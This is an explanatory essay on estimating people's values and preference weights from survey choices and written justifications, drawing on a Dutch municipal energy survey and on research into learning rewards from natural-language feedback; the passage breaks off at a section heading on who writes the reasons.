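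The council can learn more from what people leave out by asking everyone a second question: "What, if anything, counted against your choice?" If Anna still doesn't mention the view, it probably mattered little to her decision, but if she writes "the view, obviously", she cared about it even though her first answer left it out.

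## How are choices and justifications combined into one ranking?

A council that has asked residents for both choices and reasons needs a rule for combining them into one ranking of values, and the rule matters most when the two conflict. For example, a resident might want the market to decide how the municipality gets its renewable energy, but write, "Somebody has to take charge of this." If most supporters of the market want to save money, the choice suggests that this resident puts cost-effectiveness first, while the written reason suggests that leadership comes first.

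*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) proposed five methods of ranking a person's values and tested them on the Dutch municipality's energy survey. Liscio and colleagues later extended this work in the paper that uses the solar panel example. When a person's choices and words conflict, the researchers favour the words in both papers, in line with Scheffler's view that people treat what they value as a reason.

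### The Dutch energy survey

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in an online survey for Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. The public had resisted earlier sustainable energy projects, and the municipality wanted residents to help shape its policy. The survey was a *participatory value evaluation*, which asks people to consider a decision as a policymaker would, usually within realistic limits such as a budget. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a later one about heating in a district of Utrecht.

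In Súdwest-Fryslân, the limit was 100 points. The survey asked, "What do you find important for future decisions on energy policy?" and people divided their points among six policies that the organisers had developed with 45 citizens:

| Policy | What it would mean | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Municipality leads | The municipality stays in charge and takes the burden off residents | 29.05 |
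| 2. Residents do it | Residents generate their own energy | 21.72 |
| 3. Market decides | The municipality waits for companies, which must involve residents in their plans | 9.39 |
| 4. Few large sites | Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| 5. Storage | The municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
| 6. Major supplier | The municipality supplies sustainable energy to the rest of the country | 4.71 |

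(The published averages add up to about 93, not 100.)

People could then write a justification for each policy they had given points to. Altogether, 876 people wrote 3,229 justifications, an average of nearly four each. The municipality has only the points from the other 500 people.

Four annotators read the justifications, marked the words that expressed values, and agreed on a list of 18 values. Siebert and colleagues kept only values with at least 250 labels. They also dropped "necessity", despite its 431 labels, because it isn't really a value. That left cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

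These five values account for 2,098 of the 4,433 labels, so the analysis leaves out more than half of the annotations. One of the missing values is "support", meaning getting the right help, which had 215 labels. A resident might want the municipality to lead because organising solar panels is a lot of work, without caring much who is in charge. None of the five values covers that reason. Liscio and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate their methods, not to give a full account of what the residents valued.

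### Linking values to policies

To get from points to values, a system needs a *value-option matrix*, a table of ones and zeros that says which values count in favour of which option. Liscio and colleagues entered a 1 wherever at least 20 justifications for a policy, from all participants together, had that value's label. Here is their matrix, with the number of labels in brackets:

| Value | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents do it | 3. Market decides | 4. Few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Major supplier |
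|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

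Everyone starts with this matrix, and some of the methods then adjust it for each person.

Recording each value as a 1 or 0 loses a lot of information. Self-determination gets a 1 for both "municipality leads" and "residents do it", although supporters of the second policy mentioned it almost nine times as often. The fixed threshold of 20 also favours popular policies, because more people wrote about them. Self-determination gets a 0 for "major supplier", where it makes up 10% of the labels, but a 1 for "municipality leads", where it makes up only 6%.

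### Five methods

Liscio and colleagues give the example of a participant we'll call Femke. She assigns 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points to the six policies, in the order of the table.

When the ranking uses **choices only**, a value's score is the total number of points Femke gave to policies with a 1 for that value. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every policy, so it gets all 100 points. Nature has a 1 for every policy except "market decides", so it gets 100 − 30 = 70. Leadership gets 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, cooperation 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80, and self-determination 10 + 20 + 0 = 30. Her ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership, self-determination.

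The **justifications-only** method ignores the points and counts how many times each value appears in a person's justifications. Suppose Femke writes only one justification, for the policy "market decides", and it mentions only leadership. Leadership then ranks first with a score of 1, and the other four values tie at 0, whether she gave that policy 3 points or 30.

**Tie-breaking** starts from the ranking by choices and uses justifications only to separate tied values. Femke has no ties, so the ranking stays the same. But a participant who divides the points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 gets scores of 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70, with leadership and cooperation tied at 80. If the participant mentions cooperation in any justification but never mentions leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

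**Justifications over choices.** This method also starts from the ranking by choices, but looks for values that rank above one the person mentioned although the person never mentions them. It assumes that the matrix was wrong about that person and changes the 1 for the unmentioned value to a 0, for that policy only. Femke mentions leadership for "market decides", while cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature rank higher without a mention. Nature already has a 0 there. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose the 30 points she gave that policy:

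| Value | Score by choices only | Score by justifications over choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Leadership rises from fourth place to third, although its score hasn't changed.

**Consistency between justifications.** This method compares a person's justifications for different policies. Suppose that Femke instead justifies "municipality leads" with leadership and "residents do it" with self-determination. The matrix has a 1 for both values under both policies. The method changes self-determination to 0 under "municipality leads" and leadership to 0 under "residents do it", on the inference that, in each case, the value was not one of her reasons for that policy. Leadership falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20.

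That result seems perverse, because the two values Femke mentions lose points while the three she doesn't mention keep theirs. It would also affect many people, since leadership was by far the most common reason for "municipality leads" and self-determination for "residents do it".

Liscio and colleagues also combined the last three methods in sequence. They first checked consistency between justifications, then gave justifications priority over choices, and then broke ties. For Femke, who gave only one justification, this produces the same result as the table above, because cost-effectiveness and nature tie at 70 and she mentions neither.

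### What the methods assume about silence

Giving justifications priority over choices assumes that people mention every value that influenced a choice. Femke may not have said that the market would be cheaper because she thought it was too obvious, but the method treats her silence as evidence that cost didn't matter to her for that policy.

The labels can also omit values that a person mentioned, because the annotators marked a value only when it supported the choice. Bram, who accepted wind turbines even though they spoil the view, would get no label for nature and landscape. The method could then remove that value from the policy, although he had explicitly considered it.

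None of the methods changes a 0 to a 1. Suppose a resident gives all 100 points to "few large sites" and writes only that the municipality must keep control of them. In the ranking by choices, cost-effectiveness and nature score 100 and the rest score 0. Putting justifications over choices removes both values from the policy, which leaves all five values at 0. Only the tie-breaking step then puts leadership first. The resident's points have no influence on the final ranking, which is the same as the ranking by justifications only. Such cases are fairly rare, since 99 of the 2,098 labels fall in cells with a 0. On average, the combined method reduces the number of 1s in a person's matrix from 21 to about 16.

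The published pseudocode also leaves out a check described in the text, where a value loses its 1 only if the person doesn't mention it in any justification. Following the pseudocode would remove cost-effectiveness from a policy that a resident had justified with "It's cheap and somebody is in charge", just because leadership had ranked lower. Femke's result is the same with either version.

### Do the rankings match human judgment?

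To compare the methods, Siebert and colleagues asked two people who knew the survey to judge participants' value preferences. For each participant, the evaluators saw the points and the justifications, but not the rankings the methods had produced. They compared up to four pairs of values and decided whether one value mattered more to the participant, both mattered equally, or there was too little information to say.

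The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281 of them. They both judged the same pair for the same participant 269 times, but agreed only 122 times (kappa = 0.247). So even people who know the survey and have read everything a participant wrote often disagree about what that participant puts first.

On the 122 comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the ranking by choices only. Siebert and colleagues originally reported 3.31 times, using a matrix in which cooperation also had a 1 for "few large sites", although cooperation's 17 labels there fell short of the threshold. Using only justifications worked almost as well as the combined method. Using only the consistency check between justifications did slightly worse than using only choices, perhaps because the check takes points away from the values people mention.

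The ratio of 2.64 is high partly because the ranking by choices alone did badly. The combined method can have matched at most 100% of the comparisons, so choices alone matched at most 38%. Picking at random from "more", "less" and "equal" would match about 33%.

Siebert and colleagues chose the pairs from cases where the methods disagreed, which also exaggerates the difference. If the combined method matches 66 of 100 disputed pairs and the choices-only method matches 25, the ratio is 2.64. If both methods also match 80 of another 100 pairs on which they agree, the totals are 146 and 105, and the ratio falls to 1.39.

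A more basic problem is that the evaluators had read the justifications. If someone writes three times that the municipality should take charge, an evaluator will probably rank leadership first, and so will any method that counts mentions. The test therefore shows that the methods infer roughly the same values from the justifications as people do, but not that the justifications reveal what participants value or that people give the reasons that actually moved them. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to ask the participants themselves.

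Researchers could also test the rankings by predicting choices. They could hide the points and the justification for one policy, estimate a ranking from the rest, and see whether it helps predict the hidden points. This test would still depend on the matrix, but it wouldn't rely on the judgment of someone who had read the same text the method uses.

### What the matrix decides in advance

Siebert and colleagues point out that the ranking by choices always puts cost-effectiveness first or tied for first, however people divide their points, because that value has a 1 for all six policies.

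The matrix also limits which rankings are possible. Every policy with a 1 for leadership also has a 1 for cooperation, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature. In six of the ten possible pairs of values, the matrix determines which value can rank higher, and a participant's points determine only whether the two tie.

The two most popular policies, which received more than half of all points, are the least informative. Both "municipality leads" and "residents do it" have a 1 for all five values, so points given to them raise every score equally. Two people who each give all 100 points to a different one of these policies both get a five-way tie, even though their choices alone show that they want nearly opposite things.

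This explains a strange result in the average rankings. Leadership came last in the ranking based on choices, about level with self-determination, but first in the ranking based on justifications. The most popular policy was the one where the municipality takes the lead, so leadership's last place is more likely due to the matrix than to the choices themselves.

A matrix with more than two levels would allow a fairer comparison between choices and justifications. For example, each cell could contain the value's share of all the labels for that policy. Someone who gave all 100 points to "municipality leads" would then score 58 for leadership and 15 for cost-effectiveness from that choice alone. This might remove part of the advantage of justifications over choices. Both papers suggest going beyond a binary matrix, and Liscio and colleagues also suggest starting from participants' own estimates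 of their preferences.

Errors in these estimates can spread to later work. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* used the combined method's rankings and matrices to sort the 876 participants into groups that could accept a shared set of values. One version produced eight groups with very different policy rankings. "Major supplier" came first in one group and last in another. The paper suggests that a government could use such groups to offer different policies in different areas. But everyone started with the same matrix, and the matrices differ only because the method removed 1s based on what people wrote. Some of the groups may therefore differ partly in how much their members wrote.

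### Asking people about conflicts

When a person's choices and justifications lead to different rankings, the system may have misread the text, the person may disagree with how the matrix links policies to values, or the person may act differently from what they say they value. Siebert and colleagues imagine a system that would ask the person, for example, whether privacy really matters more to them than social recognition.

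A council can't question everyone, so Liscio and colleagues tested a way of deciding whom to ask first. Their system starts with the people whose ranking by choices differs most from their ranking by justifications, and asks them whether it has labelled their texts correctly. The researchers reasoned that the largest differences probably come from the largest labelling mistakes, and that correcting those would also improve the labels for everyone else.

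The system labels texts with RobBERT, a Dutch language model that Liscio and colleagues trained on the survey's own labels. Its F1-score was 0.64, and translating the texts into English for two other models raised this only to 0.65. They also measured how much labelling errors affect the final rankings, using the *Kemeny distance*:

*d* = ½ × Σ |*x*ⱼₖ − *y*ⱼₖ|

The sum runs over every ordered pair of values *j* and *k*. In the first ranking, *x*ⱼₖ is 1 if *j* is above *k*, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they tie, and *y*ⱼₖ is defined the same way for the second ranking. Two values ranked in opposite orders add 2 to the distance, and two values that tie in only one ranking add 1. With five values, the distance can range from 0 to 20.

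Rankings based on the classifier's labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by 1.88 on average. The standard deviation was 2.88, which suggests that many rankings hardly changed while a few changed a lot. The low average is encouraging, but the classifier had trained on the same texts, so the difference would probably be larger for a new survey.

The survey was over, so Liscio and colleagues used the annotators' labels as the residents' answers instead of questioning the residents. They trained the classifier on texts by 10% of the participants, then added 39 more people in each round and retrained it. They compared their strategy with choosing people at random and with choosing the texts for which the classifier's predictions were least certain.

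All three strategies worked about equally well. The classifier improved quickly under each and came close to its best score after training on roughly 30% of the justifications. After training on about 15%, choosing uncertain texts gave slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but Liscio and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

One explanation for the result is that the strategy tends to choose people who wrote very little. Two hypothetical residents, Gerrit and Hanna, both divide their points as Femke did. Gerrit writes one justification, which mentions only cost-effectiveness. His choices also put cost-effectiveness first, so the two don't contradict each other. But his justification leaves the other four values tied, which adds 1 for each of the six pairs among them, so his distance is 6. Hanna writes a lot, and her justifications put nature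 first and keep the other four values in the same order as her choices. Two pairs are reversed, so her distance is only 4. The system would question Gerrit first, although only Hanna contradicts herself. Liscio and colleagues found that their strategy kept choosing people with fewer justifications than average, who gave the classifier less text to learn from.

Large distances were also common even with the annotators' own labels. The average distance between a person's two rankings was then 8.0, so a large distance often didn't mean there was a labelling mistake. The matrix probably contributed to these distances because it puts cost-effectiveness first for everyone, so anyone who writes mainly about something else appears to contradict their own choices.

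Finally, the answers in the simulation could be used only to improve the classifier. In a real survey, people could also correct the ranking, add a reason or change their points, and some conflicts can only be resolved that way. For example, if Femke confirms that her text is about leadership, the label was correct, but it still conflicts with her points. Liscio and colleagues suggest that such questions could also help people reflect on what they want, but their simulation couldn't test this.

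### Using language models to link values and rank them

Later work offers other ways to connect options with values. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prompts a language model to imagine a large, diverse group choosing between two options and to list reasons people might prefer each one. This would suit the Dutch survey, because the reasons have to distinguish the options. Cost-effectiveness would come up when one policy seems cheaper than the other, instead of counting equally for all six policies. But the reasons would be a model's predictions of what people think, rather than reasons the residents gave.

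*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* learns the connection from people's comparisons of options, both on how well the options serve particular values and on overall preference. This is less demanding than asking everyone to rate every option on every value, but it still requires many more answers than a single survey with a comment box.

A language model could also skip the matrix and rank the values directly from what someone says. In a bachelor's thesis, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization*, van der Veek (2026) tested three models small enough to run on an ordinary computer on 20 conversations in which a chatbot had helped people reflect on their values in a decision about public safety. The models agreed well with human coders about which values were present, with kappas of at least 0.808. They agreed less with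 the coders about the order of the values, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.57, compared with 0.82 between the two coders. The models agreed more with one another (0.62 to 0.70) than with the coders, so they may share some errors.

The coders agreed far more than the evaluators of the Dutch survey had, but the two tasks were very different. A conversation devoted to someone's values contains much more evidence than a few survey answers, and Siebert and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pairs.

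### Asking the participants themselves

None of these comparisons involves the person whose values are in question, but *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) asked people to judge charts of their own values. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion over several weeks, mostly about their daily lives. A language model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which the participants had also answered themselves. Each participant compared a chart based on the model's answers with one based on their own, without knowing which was which, and 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. If the charts had been equally convincing, 15 or more would have preferred their own only about 2% of the time.

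The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Some participants objected that it gave too much weight to things they had happened to mention. The Dutch methods carry the same risk, since one remark about leadership can move several other values down. Yet 13 of the 20 participants were convinced by the end of the study that AI can understand human values. People's general impression of such a system may therefore not reliably indicate whether it has ranked their values correctly.

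The participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, and casual chats differ from reasons given for a choice. But a similar test would work for an energy survey. The council could show each resident two unlabeled rankings, one based on their points and one on their justifications, and ask which comes closer to what they think. It should also let them answer "neither".

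## How can numerical preferences be inferred from what people say?

The council needs numbers, not just a ranking, to find out how much more a resident would pay to keep wind turbines off the horizon. People who build robots and software assistants need them too, because an assistant repeatedly faces decisions that its user has never commented on. *Reward learning* tries to estimate these numbers, which are the weights a person gives to each feature of an outcome. Most reward learning infers the weights from people's choices, but some researchers have tried to infer them from ordinary remarks.

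### Praise as a measurement

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, start from a reward function that is a weighted sum:

*R* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

Each *f* is the amount of some feature in an outcome, and each *w* is how much the person wants that feature. Suppose an assistant runs a household's washing machine three times, twice on clean power and once on cheap power, so the feature counts are (2, 1). If the household's weights are 0.5 for clean and 0.1 for cheap, the three runs are worth 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 to the household.

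The assistant doesn't know those weights. It only hears "Nicely done." Sumers and colleagues use a program that scores how positive or negative a remark is, and they treat this score, the *sentiment*, as a noisy measurement of the reward:

sentiment = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + noise

The system also has to work out what the remark is about, because that determines the feature counts. "Nicely done" is about what the assistant just did, so the counts come from those three loads. "You should have waited for the sun" is about something the assistant could have done, so the counts come from that alternative. "I like using clean power" names one feature, so the system counts only that feature.

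*Bayesian linear regression* then updates the weights. It begins with a guess for each weight and a variance that expresses how unsure the guess is. If every guess is 0 with variance *v*, and the noise has variance *s*, the estimate after one remark is

*w*ᵢ = *v* × *f*ᵢ × sentiment / (*v* × (*f*₁² + *f*₂² + …) + *s*)

Suppose *v* is 1, *s* is 0.25, and the household's praise has a strength of 0.8. For "Nicely done", the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 5.25, so clean power gets a weight of 2 × 0.8 / 5.25, or about 0.30, and cheap power gets half that. If the household praises only the clean power, clean power's weight becomes 0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64.

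| Remark | Feature counts | Weight for clean power | Weight for cheap power |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nicely done" | (2, 1) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "Nicely done", with counts scaled to add up to 1 | (⅔, ⅓) | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| "Great that you used clean power" | (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0 |

Sumers and colleagues scale the counts as in the second row, so that every kind of remark carries equal weight. This removes the gap between 0.30 and 0.64 but not the more important difference, which is that when a person gives no reason, cheap power gets half as much credit as clean power only because it was present.

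More remarks can correct this, although a single remark would be enough if it named the reason. Suppose the assistant next runs one load on cheap power and the household reacts neutrally. Using the unscaled counts, the estimates move to 0.36 for clean power and 0.04 for cheap power. The weight for clean power rises even though this load used none, because if cheap power wasn't the reason for the earlier praise, clean power probably was.

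The same arithmetic applies to the Dutch energy survey. The value-option matrix has a 1 for all five values under "municipality leads", so a resident who praises that policy without giving a reason raises every value's weight equally, to about 0.15. If the resident writes "Somebody has to take charge", leadership gets a weight of 0.64 and the other four values stay at 0.

### Teaching a robot to collect shapes

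Sumers and colleagues collected remarks from 104 pairs of people playing an online game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent chat messages afterwards. Each pair played ten rounds. In 63% of the rounds, teachers judged what the learner had done. In 34% they described which features were good or bad, and in only 6% they said what the learner should have done.

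The researchers then built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new people:

- The literal learner used the regression above, with word lists to recognise shapes and colours.
- The pragmatic learner added two assumptions. It took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and it lowered the weights of features the teacher hadn't mentioned.
- The third learner was a small neural network that had learned from the human games to predict the weights directly.

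| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners also saw their scores after each level, information the programs lacked, so the pragmatic learner did very well. It did so by assuming that shapes the teacher didn't mention were less valuable. The Dutch method that prioritizes justifications over choices makes a similar assumption, which seemed doubtful there. The assumption is safer in this game because a teacher who wants the learner to succeed has good reason to name the most valuable shapes, while a resident filling in a comment box has no such reason to mention everything that matters to them.

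Naming the reason helped in practice as well as in the calculation. When the researchers replayed the human teachers' remarks one kind at a time, the pragmatic learner scored 58% with descriptions of features, 50% with judgments of what it had done, and 32% with statements of what it should have done.

### The same request with different flights on offer

A sentiment score takes no account of the options a person had. If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight", they may love JetBlue, or they may only want to point out the cheapest flight on the list, which happens to be JetBlue's. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a speaker model that allows for both:

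*P*(words | preferences, flights) = *α* × *P*action(words | preferences, flights) + (1 − *α*) × *P*reward(words | preferences)

*P*action describes a speaker who finds the best flight on the list and chooses words to get the listener to book it. *P*reward describes a speaker who states their general preferences, whatever flights are listed. *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how "nearsighted" the speaker is. Given a request, the system uses Bayes' rule to favour the preferences that would have made that request likely.

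Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of all travellers care only about flying JetBlue, and half care only about price. There are two flights, and a traveller who wants the JetBlue one is equally likely to identify it by airline or by price. When describing what they like in general, 80% of the JetBlue fans would mention JetBlue, and so would 10% of the bargain hunters. A traveller now asks for "the JetBlue flight". With *α* at 0.5, the chance that this person is a JetBlue fan depends on the prices:

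| Flights on offer | Using only the flight requested | Using only the description | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue $300, Delta $100 | 100% | 89% | 93% |
| JetBlue $100, Delta $300 | 50% | 89% | 68% |

In the first row, a bargain hunter would have wanted the other flight. In the second, both kinds of traveller want the JetBlue flight, so only the choice of words helps tell them apart, because this traveller could have said "the cheap one" but didn't.

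To test the model on real language, Lin and colleagues paired crowdworkers as customer and assistant. The customer received a set of weights for eight features of a flight, such as airline, price and number of stops, and described the best of three flights. In later rounds the assistant could guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20, so customers benefited from saying things that would also be useful in later rounds. The dataset, FlightPref, contains 2,568 messages from 813 games.

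The researchers measured how often the estimated weights picked the right flight from 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time:

| Method | Right flight |
|---|---|
| Only the flight requested (*α* = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the description (*α* = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (*α* = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Three of the eight weights known exactly, nothing known about the rest | 60.2% |

Most of the benefit came from treating the words as a description of what the person likes. Also using the flight they requested raised accuracy by just 1.3 points, though it helped more after five or more messages. Lin and colleagues noticed that people keep mentioning their strongest likes and dislikes, whereas each new choice gives some information about all eight features. Each justification is therefore most useful when there are few of them, as in the council's case.

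These figures could be too high for a survey, because Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the pairs had understood each other best. They could also be too low, because a council knows what its residents chose, whereas customers in the games didn't click on a flight. The system had to work out from the message which one they meant, and it was right only 74% of the time.

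The speaker model seems to help, since two versions that inferred preferences directly from words, without considering what else the speaker might have said, were five to six points less accurate. But a fixed *α* of 0.5 is crude. Accuracy would have reached 62.9% if the system had always chosen correctly whether to rely on the request or the description. Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as an example of a message where even a human reader might not know which to use.

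### Talking about this decision or about all of them

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studied what leads people to speak with only the immediate situation in mind. Participants played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. A guide could give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or describe a feature ("spotted is worth +1"). Some tourists would visit only the patch the guide could see, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches.

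Almost all of the 99 guides used both kinds of advice, but they preferred instructions for tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions for those with more to visit. A system can therefore treat an instruction as evidence that the speaker was thinking only of the mushrooms in view. Sumers and colleagues tested a program that inferred both the weights and how far ahead the guide was looking. Its choices on new patches earned 0.94 on average, compared with 0.79 for a program that took the advice literally. Programs that always assumed a short view, or always a long one, did worse than the program that inferred it.

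Overestimating how far ahead a speaker is looking does more harm than underestimating it. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that overestimated this drew conclusions that were too general and did worse than a literal listener. A resident who writes, "Just let the municipality get on with it," may hold a lasting view about who should run things, or may be impatient with a project that has dragged on for six years. If the resident is only impatient, a council that records a high weight for leadership and applies it to next year's housing plan is making the same error.

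### Language models as the speaker

All these speaker models chose from short menus or learned from a few thousand messages about one subject. Large language models offer a way around this because they can estimate how probable any sentence is in any situation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model to play a person with a particular goal, then measures how probable the user's words would be coming from that person. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. Repeating this for every goal on a list gives the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. The list also includes a person with no stated goal. If the user's words are most probable from that person, the system treats its list as incomplete and asks the model for new goals.

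For the energy survey, the council could have the model answer as a resident who puts leadership first and as one who puts cost first, and compare how likely each would be to write "Somebody has to take charge." Nobody would have to label any texts. The comparison would give a probability for each kind of resident, but to get weights, the council would have to describe residents with different weights to the model.

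The evidence for the method is modest. In a grocery-shopping task and a household robot task, human raters found its results no better than those of a language model that read the whole conversation and acted on it. Another language model played the users, so the tests reveal little about how well the method works with real people. A year later, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the role-playing from the method. The new version asks a model which of two sets of goals is more likely given the conversation, and ranks the sets by how often they win. It now relies on the model's judgment of what people mean and no longer models how they choose their words.

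There is some reason to doubt language models' estimates of what a speaker would say. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) studied remarks about prices, which people often exaggerate. Splitting the task into the steps of a speaker model brought the language models' interpretations closer to human ones. But the match was better when a model supplied only the background expectations, such as what things usually cost, than when it also estimated what a speaker would say. *PragReST* (2026) likewise cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models struggled with implied meanings, though newer models may do better.

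Models can have poor background expectations too. Google Research's post *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without special training, they often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. The accompanying paper, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), describes training models to update their estimates of a user's preferences more like an ideal Bayesian assistant. Those estimates were based on users' choices of flights, not their words. Still, a model that expects everyone to want the cheapest flight might also read thrift into a justification that doesn't mention money.

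### When people are vague

The regression by Sumers and colleagues uses the same noise variance for every remark, so "Fine, I suppose" counts as a precise report of mild pleasure. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let the noise depend on the remark. Their system learns how someone wants a car or a robot arm to move, from corrections that the person makes by hand while talking. They call a direct model of how people would phrase such remarks "not feasible". Instead, a language model reads each remark and estimates which features it concerns, how far each weight should move, and how confident it is. The update for each weight is

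new weight = old weight + (*s* × correction + suggested shift) / (*p* × *s* + 1)

Here *s* is the variance of the language model's suggestion, which is small when the model is confident, and *p* is how firmly the system keeps its old estimate. If *p* is 1 and the model is confident, with *s* at 0.25, what the person says gets four times as much weight as what they do with their hands (0.8 against 0.2). If the model is doubtful, with *s* at 4, the weights are reversed, to 0.2 for speech and 0.8 for actions.

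The Dutch methods that prioritise justifications over choices do so even when the justifications are vague. A council could instead use a rule like this one, under which "The municipality must take charge" could override a resident's points but "It seems best" could not.

In simulations, QuickLAP did about as well using only words as it did using words and steering together, because the simulated users named the obstacles they wanted to avoid. Real drivers were less direct, saying things like "move to the right lane", and one told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. With 15 such drivers, the combined method came significantly closer to the intended weights than either words or steering alone. The method depends on the language model's uncertainty estimates being accurate, which Abi Nader and colleagues assumed but did not test.

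A system can also ask people to check what it has inferred about their preferences. *From Weights to Words* turns the model's inferences into plain sentences after each choice, and the person can confirm them, remove them or, in another version, change their strength. This feedback then shapes the estimate of the weights. A resident would only have to recognise a wrong inference, which is easier than writing a complete justification.

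### When people are strategic

Averaging over many remarks reduces noise but does not correct deliberate exaggeration. Suppose clean power is worth 0.8 to a household that always speaks as though the value were 1.6. With the same variances as before, the estimate is 1.28 after one remark and 1.56 after ten. By then the standard deviation is only 0.16, even though the estimate is about twice the true value.

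Exaggeration distorts the inferred trade-offs when people exaggerate some reasons more than others. For instance, a resident who doesn't want turbines near their house may describe the landscape as priceless and leave out their worry about the house's sale price. Exaggerating every reason equally does little harm, because all the weights rise by the same factor and the trade-offs stay the same.

In theory, even a helpful speaker might exaggerate. A mushroom guide who cares only about what the tourist picks should call spotted mushrooms +2 when they are really +1, to make the tourist more likely to take them. Sumers and colleagues found that their guides often chose the true description anyway, but those guides had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Residents who answer a survey might, because they want different things from the same budget. A speaker model can include a motive to persuade,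 but the council then learns less from what residents say, just as mentions of sustainability were less informative when half of the solar buyers would have made them regardless.

### Assigned preferences and real ones

In these experiments, the researchers gave people preferences to convey. Teachers in the shape game read the values off the screen, Lin and colleagues' instructions called the flight preferences "fake", and QuickLAP's drivers first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach. Because the researchers knew the true weights, they could check their estimates against them. The test of the Dutch rankings had no known true weights to check against.

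But assigned preferences leave out much of what makes moral and political trade-offs difficult. Someone told that price counts for −1 and stops for −0.5 knows exactly what they want. Few residents could say how much landscape they would give up for self-determination, and some may work it out only as they write. Ma and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people construct preferences in this way during a conversation. A person's justification may then be an honest record of a weight they have only just formed and may not keep.

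Features like price and color are also easier to work with than values, because a flight's price is a number and "pink" has only a few synonyms. Readers disagree about which texts express self-determination at all, and someone has to decide how much of it each energy policy provides. A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one feature can always make up for the loss of another. People reject that assumption when they say that no amount of money could compensate for damage to the climate.

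Finally, the council would have only a few justifications from each resident. In the regression, a value that can't be linked to any of a resident's remarks keeps its starting weight of 0 and its full variance. Unless the council also checks the variance, a resident who never mentions nature will look like someone who doesn't care about it. The council could instead start each resident's weights at the average of the other residents' weights. That would probably improve most of the estimates, but it would make people with unusual values look more ordinary than they are.

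## Do explanations improve models trained on human preferences?

Developers of AI assistants also infer what people want mostly from choices without reasons. Raters mark the best of several answers to the same prompt. Many developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a Bradley–Terry score, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the comparisons to make the assistant more likely to give the chosen answers and less likely to give the rejected ones.

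A comparison without an explanation shows only which answer the rater preferred. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to buy solar panels. One answer covers the savings in three plain sentences, while the other covers the emissions at length, under headings. If the rater picks the second, the training data doesn't show whether they chose it for its focus on emissions, its length or its headings.

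Reward models can learn to favor the wrong feature, such as length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on English comparisons. It preferred the better answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse answer was longer, even though raters had been told that length should rarely matter. A reward model trained on comparisons in other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, so the problem varies with the data. A reason such as "it gives the right date" would show that the rater's preference was based on accuracy rather than length, but this helps only if the training method can use the reason.

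### Who writes the reasons

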